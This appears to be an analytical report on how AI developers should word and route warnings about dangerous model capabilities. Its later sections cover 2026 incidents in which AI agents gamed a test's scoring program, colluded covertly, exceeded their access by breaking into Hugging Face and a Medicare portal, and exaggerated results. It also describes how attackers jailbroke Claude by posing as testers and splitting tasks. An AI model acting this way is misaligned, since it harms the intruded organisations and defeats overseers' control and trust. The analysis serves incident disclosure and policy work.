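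Even a rough estimate can settle some decisions. If the chance of criminals choosing this software could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, the final probability ranges from 1.5% to 18%. The hospital should keep its software connected throughout this range, so it does not need a better estimate. The clinic's decision could go either way at the bottom of the range, but it would lose little by disconnecting. A developer can see which uncertainties matter only if it knows roughly how much each recipient would lose by taking precautions.

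The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000, but a hospital close to bankruptcy would not. It also depends on whose losses count. A hospital that left out the harm to its patients would wait too long, and a health authority might reasonably tell it to act sooner. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of presenting risk estimates in a form that is useful for decisions and honest about uncertainty. The clinic can't compare a label such as "moderate" or "critical" with its 2%.

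### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule will often take precautions against something that doesn't happen. If the clinic received ten warnings, each with a 10% chance of an attack, it would spend $100,000 on precautions and on average avoid one loss of $500,000. Nine of the ten warnings would look like mistakes. Many people who issue warnings fear that recipients will then ignore the next one.

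Mileti and Sorensen list the belief that false alarms make people ignore later warnings among the myths that weaken warning systems. At the time of their review, 70% of hurricane evacuation warnings in the United States were false alarms, and people still tolerated them. Under the cost-loss rule, this tolerance can be reasonable. If three warnings in ten are right, leaving home makes sense for anyone whose evacuation costs less than 30% of the loss it would prevent. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that officials in doubt should warn, because failing to warn of a real disaster is worse than raising a false alarm.

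But they expect people to respond less if false alarms are frequent, unexplained, and expensive to act on. If officials explain what happened, a false alarm may even leave people better informed about the hazard.

Other sources are more worried about false alarms. Basher notes that tsunami warnings, which then relied mostly on earthquake measurements, had frequent and costly false alarms. In *How can the Sendai framework be implemented for disaster risk reduction*, an interview study from Iran, one participant said the country's flood warning system made so many mistakes that people no longer believed it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that false alarms about AI would damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

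This evidence is thin on both sides. One interviewee's impression cannot show how the Iranian public behaves, and the interviewee also blamed obsolete technology and late warnings, which would harm trust even without false alarms. Mengesha does not test the claim on AI warnings. The hurricane figure is more than 35 years old and concerns a familiar danger, where people can see why the forecast was wrong when a storm turns out to sea.

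People who receive a hurricane warning can later see whether the storm came. But if hospitals disconnect their software after a warning about an AI model and no attack follows, they can't tell whether criminals gave up, never had the model, or were never interested, so a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Developers would therefore have to go back to recipients and explain what they had expected, what had happened and what they had learned. They could also spare some recipients unnecessary trouble by saying who is not in danger. Mileti and Sorensen point out that in most emergencies, most people who hear a warning are safe and need to know that they are.

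In past disasters, scientists delayed telling officials about a danger because they were afraid of raising a false alarm, and officials then waited for more information before telling the public. OpenAI did the opposite when it warned about Astra in August 2026. The warning would have been defensible even if later tests had not confirmed it, because the company was clear about its uncertainty.

### Where the response model can go wrong

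A developer that wants to start from the recipient's decision may not know what that decision is, and finding out can be difficult. Argentina's weather service gave several decision-makers the same written warning and asked each to mark the affected area on a map without consulting the others. Scolobig and colleagues show that the maps were very different. The service spent about two years on workshops, surveys and interviews, and learned that its warnings did not fit the needs of emergency managers. It then created a permanent department of social scientists and introduced colour-coded maps, simpler names for types of weather, and published thresholds.

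The Argentine service dealt with one country and a familiar set of hazards. An AI developer would need to understand hospitals, power companies, banks and DNA suppliers in many countries, and its model may be out of date within two years. The developer could instead give the finding to an organisation that already knows the recipients. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, a review of earlier studies, describes a similar arrangement for a cyclone warning on India's east coast in 2003. The national warning was a technical report that covered a large area and did not say whether people should evacuate. It passed through several layers of government to district administrators, who decided what to advise.

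An intermediary of this kind can turn a warning into a response, since local officials know which roads flood and a health agency knows which hospitals can run on paper records. But each layer takes time and can change the message. The developer would still need to hear from the final recipients to know whether the advice had reached them in a usable form.

A warning designed for particular recipients also misses those nobody thought of. Before Chernobyl, emergency planners prepared for radiation within 10 miles of a nuclear plant, but the accident showed that people 50 or 100 miles away could also be in danger. In 2004, officials in Mauritius learned of the Indian Ocean tsunami from international news and were still issuing warnings when its effects reached the island. Without a public source, they would have heard even later. A small supplier of clinic software might depend on the news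 to learn that a model can attack products like its own.

People also pass warnings on. In the emergencies for which Mileti and Sorensen had data, a median of 38% of warned people first heard the warning from an informal source, such as a neighbour or relative. A public warning gives people accurate information to pass on, whereas if only selected recipients have the facts, everyone else may hear a garbled version.

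The most serious weakness of tailoring a warning to its recipient is that the developer may leave out whatever would embarrass the company or lead the recipient to cancel its contract. A developer might tell hospitals to install an update, for example, without mentioning that the model had also got round its safeguards. Each recipient would get a message that seemed complete, and none could see what the others had received.

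Honest tailoring can also undermine trust in the developer. If the clinic is told to disconnect now and the hospital is told to stay connected, their staff may compare notes and conclude that the developer doesn't know what it is doing. Scolobig and colleagues report clear evidence that contradictory information harms people's responses. The developer can limit both problems by giving every recipient the same account of the finding and its evidence, then adding separate advice with reasons. The hospital could then see that its advice differs because disconnecting would do it more harm, and it could reject the advice if the developer had misjudged its situation.

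### What a push does better

A warning that starts from the finding is faster because the sender doesn't have to consult anyone. Scolobig and colleagues note that scientists can issue hazard-based warnings quickly from their own data, whereas impact-based warnings can be delayed because agencies must first pool what they know about the weather, buildings and population. Automatic alarms are fastest, but they work only if people already know what the alarm means and what to do. If a thief had just copied a dangerous model, a developer would be wrong to spend a week interviewing hospitals before telling anyone.

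Outsiders can also check a push more easily. Everyone receives the same document on the same date, so a regulator or journalist can compare it with later events and with what other companies published, and the developer has less room to favour some recipients. It is also much easier to write a law that requires a company to publish a report within 15 days than one that requires it to understand its recipients.

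A push can also be useful to people who understand their own situation better than the sender does. A hospital with a skilled security team might prefer the full test results on the first day to a simplified recommendation a week later. There may also be no good advice yet, and waiting for it would keep recipients from working out their own response.

When a developer finds a dangerous capability, it usually makes sense to publish a short statement first, while preparing more specific warnings for those who can act. The public statement reaches people the developer forgot to warn and guards against information being filtered out, while the specific warnings make action more likely. If even a general statement would help attackers, as with some biological findings, the developer can only send the specific warnings, and needs more outside scrutiny of whom it warned and what it told them.

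### Response plans filed in advance

Developers would not have to guess what recipients need if recipients told them in advance. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, a collection of plans in which organisations commit to specific actions in given scenarios. A public authority would keep the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios.

AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans. Each plan would set out the trigger for action, the organisation's response, and the money and staff set aside for it. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format, so the authority could compare them and look for gaps. It might find, for instance, that a software maker expected hospitals to install an emergency repair in a week, while the hospitals had allowed a month. The public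 could see many of the scenarios, but only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the plans.

In the hospital case, the large hospital might file a plan to test its backups once any model could break into its software in more than one trial in ten, and to disconnect the software once criminals had such a model. A developer whose model succeeded in 6 of 10 trials would immediately know that the hospital needed a warning and how the hospital would respond. Together, such plans would list the thresholds that the cost-loss rule produces, worked out by the people who know the costs.

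Experience with disease outbreaks suggests that it helps to settle such thresholds in advance, because an early signal is of little use when nobody has decided what it should trigger. *Assessing policy readiness for climate-informed infectious disease early warning systems in Vietnam*, which draws on policy documents and consultations with officials, describes a form of surveillance that could pick up an outbreak a day or two earlier than usual. A technical officer told the researchers that "most of the time we do not act strongly on that". The documents they reviewed did not set standard warning levels or link risk assessments to particular warnings.

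Mengesha also cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapses when the players don't know how much money is needed, even among those who want it to succeed. Mengesha argues that each player becomes less confident that the others will contribute, and that AI companies are in a similar position. A registry might help by showing companies how others intended to respond, but it would not show where the danger begins, which is what the players didn't know.

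Organisations have little reason to file honest plans unless they gain something. Mengesha suggests that good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power, or the right to bid for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This would discourage empty promises, but it would also give companies a reason to choose triggers that are vague or unlikely to be met. The authority would have to judge the triggers as well as check whether companies had acted on them.

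Mengesha acknowledges several other ways the registry could fail. The scenarios may be too narrow to include the next danger or too broad to prepare for. Organisations may file impressive plans that they lack both the means and the intention to carry out, and those plans may make others feel safe. Companies could try to keep awkward scenarios off the list, while officials could add scenarios to enlarge their powers. Companies may also prefer to stay vague, since a firm plan limits how freely they can negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors.

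Plans can also be too rigid. Mileti and Sorensen advise officials to set broad criteria for issuing a warning but to leave room for human judgment, except where a danger moves so fast that only an automatic alarm would work. A hospital that had promised to disconnect its software at a certain threshold might reach that threshold while half its patients were in surgery. It would need to be able to depart from the plan and explain why, but a bond would make departing expensive.

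The registry would also show what each hospital would disconnect and how long that would take. This would help an attacker, so the authority would have to protect it at least as carefully as developers protect their test results. A small organisation, such as a clinic with one part-time computer technician, is unlikely to file a plan and can't post a bond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) argues that responsibilities should reflect who actually controls the models and their uses, who has the information, and who can respond. On that principle, the software maker or a health agency could file one plan for many clinics.

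Mengesha thinks the registry could start without an international agreement, or even without every company in one country taking part. A minimal version needs a set of scenarios, some organisations willing to file plans, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises in which the participants talk through a crisis. One developer, one software maker and a few hospitals could start with one scenario, in which a model breaks into hospital software. An exercise would quickly show whether a hospital's night staff knew how to disconnect the software.

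## What does each audience need to know in order to act?

If a developer plans a warning around what the recipient must do, it has to know what each recipient can do. For example, a minister can change the law but has to rely on a hospital to close its login page.

| Audience | What it can do | What it needs | How soon | What it cannot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security defenders | Repair software, block attackers, search their records | The affected product and version, and traces of the attack in a form their tools can read | Hours to days | A general rating of how dangerous the model is |
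| Public-health defenders | Tighten DNA screening, watch for outbreaks | The type of agent and the stage of work the model helps with, in a confidential briefing | Hours for a suspicious order, weeks for a general ability | The model's actual answers |
| Regulators | Demand tests, impose fines | The full report, with methods and evidence | Before release | A conclusion without the evidence |
| Ministers | Spend money, propose laws, direct agencies | One page with the decision, its deadline and the cost of waiting | Well before the deadline | Raw test records |
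| Other developers | Test their own models, repair the same weakness | A working example of the problem and any fix that worked | Days | News of a weakness with no example |
| Business customers | Limit what the model can reach, switch supplier | Failure rates for the version they use, and notice of changes | Before a change takes effect | Details of how the developer trained the model |
| Independent researchers | Repeat tests and find faults in them | Methods, data and transcripts | While people still use the model | A bare score |
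| The public | Protect themselves, choose products, vote | Who is in danger, what to do and how sure the developer is | As soon as they can act | A score with nothing to compare it to |

Some of these needs conflict, since a criminal or a competitor could also use the test method that a researcher wants.

### Sorting information by recipient

Kolt and colleagues sort a developer's information into three categories. The first, development and deployment, includes training methods, computing power, planned training runs and patterns of use, and only governments would receive it. The second, risks and harms, includes test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities. The third, mitigations, covers safeguards and internal controls, including times when the controls failed. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would receive the second and third categories,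 while customers and the public would receive none of the three.

Kolt and colleagues do not define the boundary between the categories, which they admit overlap. Their lists of examples for cyber security and biology show how hard it is to sort information. In biology, evaluations of a model's skill, such as its ability to design experiments, go only to governments, while evaluations of its biological risks also go to rivals and experts. A test of whether a model can plan an experiment with a dangerous virus could belong in either group.

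Suppose testers find a fine-tuning method that doubles a model's score on such a test. An outside expert needs the method to judge whether the result is real. A rival could use it to test its own model more thoroughly, or to build a better biology product. Kolt and colleagues would share the fine-tuning methods that testers use, but would give only governments the methods that improve a model's biological abilities. This method fits both descriptions. A developer could give it to governments and vetted experts, and tell the rival only that ordinary tests underestimate what these models can do. A government laboratory could then use the method to test the rival's model.

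In the invented hospital example, Kolt and colleagues' allocation would send evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws to governments, rival developers and experts. The software's maker and the hospitals would receive nothing directly, although they are the ones who can repair it. They would have to rely on a government agency to pass the news on. Kolt and colleagues wanted mainly to improve policy and developers' own safety practices, and their allocation suits those aims better than defence. They also leave open whether developers should report on fixed dates or when a model crosses a threshold, and whether governments should receive reports on a different schedule from other developers.

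### What defenders could use from the GTG-1002 report

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

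The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes said it had obtained passwords, but they did not work.

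Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it noticed the attack.

Many security specialists were unimpressed because they had expected indicators of compromise, traces of an attack that defenders can search for in their own records, such as a web address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had none and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Another specialist, quoted by The Stack, said such reports usually include addresses, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and recommendations. A month earlier, the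 security firm Volexity had published indicators in a report on a different group that it believed was using AI.

The complaint is accurate. Anthropic describes six phases of the attack but gives no addresses or file fingerprints, and does not name the hacking tools that the group connected to Claude. A hospital could not have used the 13-page report to search its network for this group.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Outsiders can't check what these partners received or when. One possible reason for keeping indicators private is that publishing them would show attackers which traces to change. But GTG-1002 had lost its accounts by November, so it knew that Anthropic had found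 it.

Indicators also go out of date, because attackers can rent new servers cheaply. After two months, the indicators would mainly have helped organisations check whether the group had already broken in. Anthropic had notified the victims it knew about, so any victims it had missed that had no sharing agreement lost the most.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted different details. She asked which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in and where the model had failed, and she suggested publishing prompts and code samples. Those details would help someone who designs detection systems, but a hospital with one technician would get more use from a list of addresses to block.

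Defenders have since received information that stays useful for longer. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists more than two dozen techniques that GTG-1002 used. One was to create a hidden user account so the group could return later. A hospital can look for accounts that nobody recognises, and this check will still work after the attackers change servers.

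A list of techniques can also miss what made an attack unusual. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 30 techniques in the GTG-1002 campaign, about as many as dozens of less dangerous attackers had used. They argue that GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude link the steps and choose what to do next, which ATT&CK had no category for. Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

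Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year. About 69% had used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) say that defenders can't see attackers developing tools, because this happens on the attackers' own machines. Movement through a network looks like what ordinary attackers do, and they say existing detection systems can catch it. Their employer, Vectra AI, sells such systems, so it benefits from this conclusion. But if they are right about what defenders can see, a developer can help most by reporting how attackers prepare. For example, it could tell the maker of hospital software that several banned users had asked how to attack its product.

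Public-health defenders lack an established channel for such warnings, and the intelligence needed to interpret them is often highly classified. Hersman suggests using "tear lines", less secret versions of documents that officials write for people without full clearance. A DNA supplier could then learn which kinds of order to examine more closely without learning how the government knew. If a developer suspected that a particular user was about to place a dangerous order, the supplier would need to be told within hours.

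### What regulators and ministers can use

A regulator needs the evidence behind a developer's conclusion, including anything that counts against it, and staff who can assess that evidence. Kolt and colleagues would choose government recipients that can keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain independent. Perhaps few agencies have all four qualities. British regulators told a workshop that they had too few technical experts and struggled to recruit more, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* by Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025).

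Security agencies need different material from regulators. Hersman would have companies send security agencies patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and outputs, findings about models' abilities, and evidence of foreign targeting. She would exclude proprietary information and records that identify users. Kolt and colleagues would give governments details of how companies train their models. Both could be right about different agencies, since a regulator checking whether a company tested its model properly may need to know how it was trained, but an analyst tracking a weapons programme probably doesn't. Kolt and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that developers send some information to only some parts of government.

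Ministers need to know where the technology is heading, because budgets and laws take months or years. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that policymakers knew too little about the trend in AI's cyber abilities and should not have been surprised by Anthropic's Mythos. He cited an AI system that found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in 2024. Researchers at Berkeley used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google's system had found about 20 by that summer.

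These figures don't show whether Mythos was a sudden jump, because Mythos Preview's first users found many more flaws but also had many more people searching. A minister could judge the trend better from one test repeated on each new model with the same time and computing power.

Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. This would suit the Forum because it runs one of the existing channels. He also asked for "signal rather than volume", which is sensible advice for a minister's briefing as long as someone other than the company can check what the briefing left out.

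### What developers tell each other

A developer that learns of a weakness in a rival's safeguards can check whether its own model has the same problem. It needs a working example, but not the name of the user who found the weakness.

The six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share such information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

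- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

"Threats" has a narrow meaning in the agreement. It covers a gang that tries to steal a model, but probably not a gang that uses a model anyone can download to attack hospitals.

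The Frontier Model Forum says its members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse, planning for incidents and doing safety research. For example, a company may create training data to close a known safety gap, but the list does not include making a product more capable. This limit could be hard to enforce, because a developer can also use a good test of hacking ability to find where its model needs to improve.

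None of the nine purposes clearly covers warning an outsider. If one member told another about the flaws in the hospital software, the second member could use the information to test its own model or repair its own systems, but it might need permission to tell a hospital.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts whose purpose could be harmless or dangerous. In May, it called the first year's results "promising" and said they included concrete safety improvements at member companies.

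Neither update gives the number of items members shared or describes a weakness that someone repaired as a result. Outsiders can't tell whether one company supplies most of the material, how long members wait before sharing, or what happens to a member that misuses the material. The Forum could publish the number of items in each category and the typical delay without revealing technical details. Even these figures might expose a company in a group of six, so the Forum may have to combine several months of data.

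The agreement also leaves out non-member developers, including xAI, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Kolt and colleagues would open their scheme to any frontier developer that contributes information. This requirement rewards companies for sharing, but a careless developer that contributes nothing may be the one that most needs to hear about a weakness. Waiving the requirement for urgent safety problems would reduce this risk.

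Competition law complicates all such arrangements, because rivals that pool information can look like a cartel. Hersman cites a 2014 statement by two US competition authorities as evidence that well-designed sharing can avoid the problem. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on competition law and export controls. He also wanted agencies to explain when they might have to disclose information that a company had given them voluntarily.

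### Customers and independent researchers

A business customer needs to know how the model will perform on the customer's own tasks. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to read messages from patients and book appointments. The hospital can stop the assistant from opening attachments, require a person to approve each change, or keep a paper system as a backup. To choose among these precautions, it needs failure rates for the version it is buying, measured on similar tasks.

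A customer could use the prompt-injection rates that OpenAI published for Astra and its predecessor to estimate how many attacks would succeed. If the hospital received 10,000 malicious messages a year, and they were as hard to resist as those in OpenAI's tests, about 377 would have fooled the older model and 21 would fool Astra. The hospital could accept 21 wrong appointments, but not 21 leaks of patient records. A developer can't decide for every customer which failures are acceptable, but it can publish the rate, describe the attacks it tested and explain which settings reduce the risk.

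Customers also need notice before a developer changes a model or its safeguards, since either change could break their systems. Anthropic had no time to give notice when it suspended Fable 5, but it could have advised customers beforehand to keep a second supplier or a manual process ready.

Independent researchers can find mistakes that a developer's staff have missed, if they can see how the developer ran its tests. Kolt and colleagues propose giving approved experts roughly the same information that participating developers would receive, including the code and data behind safety tests. These experts would also advise governments on what to ask companies for.

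To qualify, experts would need relevant knowledge, very good information security and a talent for spotting weaknesses. The security requirement would protect dangerous details, but it would exclude many university researchers who can't afford secure facilities. Developers could still publish the less sensitive parts of a test for everyone. They should do this while the model is in use, because criticism can't protect anyone once the company has replaced the model.

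### How wording and numbers change what people understand

Ministers and the public often see only a sentence or a single number. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues studied part of a safety case about cyber misuse and wrote advice for presenting such arguments to executives and officials, but they did not test the advice on readers.

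Their calculations show how a single number can mislead. The part they studied had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each, because 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, its confidence in the whole would fall to 48%. A more thorough argument with more components could score lower still, so a minister who saw only the totals might prefer a careless argument with fewer components.

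Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning, the level of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. They would also define phrases like "unacceptable risk" numerically, for example as a specific chance of losing more than a specific sum. This would prevent the confusion that O'Brien and colleagues feared from words like "high".

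Most of the evidence on how readers react comes from other fields. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which patients were more willing to take a drug when told they had a 90% chance of no side effects than when told the equivalent, a 10% chance of having them. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance of harm when describing AI risks, because reassuring words may encourage people to take more risk. But wording that makes people more cautious also steers them. A developer could give both figures, saying that in 10 attempts its model broke in 6 times and failed 4 times.

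Barrett and colleagues also cite research that people prefer graphs of the range of possible outcomes to words or numbers alone. People may still misread the graphs, so Barrett and colleagues want developers to test their messages in randomised trials run by someone other than the people who wrote them. Findings from medicine may not apply to AI, where readers have less experience of the danger and may already have strong opinions about the companies.

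In one example from AI, Anthropic wrote in its GTG-1002 report that the attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations and that it had confirmed a handful of intrusions. CyberScoop, a specialist publication, wrote that Anthropic claimed the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". One error proves little about readers, but Anthropic might have prevented it by giving an exact number of break-ins, since people remember "30" more easily than "a handful".

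The public can do little with technical indicators, but it can use reports of misuse to judge companies and press for better laws. These reports may come out months after the events they describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted as early as the previous December. A nine-month delay is probably acceptable for a report that helps people judge a company's record, but far too long for a warning that someone needs to act on.

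### One finding, three messages

Suppose the developer in the hospital case writes to hospital security teams, the health minister and the public. All three messages could begin with the same facts, so that nobody gets a more flattering account than anyone else:

> On 1 March our unreleased AI model broke into a test copy of a hospital scheduling program in 6 of 10 attempts. We know of no attack on a real hospital that used this method. The program's maker has our results and expects to finish a fix by 1 May.

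The message to hospital security teams continues:

> Version 4 of the program is vulnerable. Every successful attack began at the remote login page, so close that page to the internet today if your staff can manage without it. Look for administrator accounts that nobody recognises. This week, check that you can restore the schedule from a backup. You can keep using the program for now, because we do not think criminals have a model this capable yet. We will call you if that changes. Please tell us by Friday what you have done, and ring the number below at any hour with questions. Do not share this message outside your hospital.

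The message to the minister continues:

> Please decide by 15 April whether to pay for extra technicians to install the repair. Without them, hospitals will probably finish in September. Criminals could have a model like ours by August, although it may take them until next May. The health agency expects that extra technicians would cost $2 million and let hospitals finish by July. If you decide after 15 April, the agency may not be able to hire them in time.

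The message to the public continues:

> You do not need to change or cancel an appointment. Hospitals that use this program have instructions for protecting it. If someone who claims to be from your hospital asks for a password or payment, hang up and ring the number on your appointment letter. We do not know how soon criminals will have a model like ours. We will publish an update on 1 May, even if nothing has changed.

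Only the hospitals learn which version is vulnerable and where the attacks began. They need both facts to protect themselves, but a criminal who read them in a newspaper would know what to attack. The minister can't act on these details, for example by closing a login page, so sharing them with the minister would add another place they could leak from.

The minister's message is mostly about dates, because the decision depends on whether hospitals can finish before criminals catch up. It gives the whole range, from August to the following May, to show the minister that the spending might prove unnecessary. Hospitals can check a backup right away without this forecast, because checking takes little effort. But they need to know what would change the advice, since they may later have to consider disconnecting the program.

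The public message starts with what people don't need to do, because a patient who cancels an operation out of fear could come to more harm than one whose hospital is attacked. In it, the developer also admits what it doesn't know and promises an update on a fixed date, so journalists can notice if none comes.

The developer could test drafts like these before it has a real finding to report. It could ask a few technicians, officials and patients to read them and say what they would do next. If several patients said they would cancel their appointments, it would know to rewrite the message.

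## How soon, and to whom, did developers report their own incidents in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. The developers had to discover these incidents before they could report them, which took between nine days and about four months where the dates are public. They then differed widely in how quickly they told the victims.

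| Case | Intrusion | Developer knew | Developer told the victim | An authority learned | The public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; any notice from OpenAI unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September, from the agency that runs the portal | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
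| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Week of 27 July | 27 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between 21 July and 26 August | Unknown |
| Google and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 19 September | Unknown |

### Hugging Face published before OpenAI knew

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, shut out an intruder on 13 July. Three days later it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, though it did not know which model the agent ran on. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, but it advised users to replace their access tokens and had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

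According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer and asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact a day earlier. On 19 July, an alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, and staff began stopping the test that had caused it. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords and tokens among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server.

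OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face. That figure fits the public statement better than the private notice, which OpenAI says it sent on the ninth day after the attack began.

Going by these dates, OpenAI hardly delayed reporting the incident once it understood what had happened, but its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a software server as a message board. The on-call staff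 advised that the test could continue.

On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded that server, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The next day OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

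OpenAI could warn JFrog within a day because it could follow the usual routine for software flaws, but it had no comparable routine for agents that secretly worked together. The company says in its report that such behaviour does not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* was more critical, and described the timeline as the most interesting part of the report.

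OpenAI's explanation is plausible for May, when nobody had seen agents behave like this on such a scale. It is weaker for 5 July, because responders knew by then that agents had taken over a server inside the company. A cautious team might have kept the tests off until it knew how the agents had worked together to do it.

Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. OpenAI published the full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

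Hugging Face published its own post-mortem four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and found that Hugging Face's contained lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text. OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Some of the missing detail might have helped attackers, but the instructions for a published test seem unlikely to have done so.

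### What METR and Redwood could investigate

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report, and described the terms of the work in unusual detail.

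The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the alarm of 19 July. The company's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope, so the investigators could not judge whether it should have noticed or reported the incident sooner.

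OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days on site. The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and spoke at some length with nine researchers. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

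There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. They warn that it made mistakes, could have deceived them without their noticing, and may have been too charitable to the agents.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as these findings, still described an attempt to steal solutions. The difference matters to other companies trying to prevent a similar attack, because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents'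 motive.

METR wants later investigations to also examine what in a model's training led to the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

### Eighty-three days before Medicare heard

In the Medicare case, OpenAI told no one outside the company until about a month after it learned what had happened. Much of the evidence comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order.

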